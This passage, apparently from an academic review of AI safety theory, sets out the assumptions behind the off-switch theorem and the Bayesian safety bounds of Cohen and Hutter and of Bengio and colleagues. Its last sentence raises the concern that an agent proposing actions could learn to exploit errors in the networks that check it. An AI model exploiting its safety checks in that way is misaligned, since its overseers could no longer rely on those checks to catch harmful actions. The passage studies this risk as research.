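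None of the papers discussed here shows that its theorem holds for a large deployed agent. The off-switch theorem would require such an agent to have correct beliefs about human preferences, and the bounds of Cohen and Hutter and of Bengio and colleagues would require its hypotheses to include the true world. The agent would also have to compute, or closely approximate, a posterior over those hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do this, but acknowledge that the agent proposing the actions might then learn to exploit the networks' errors.
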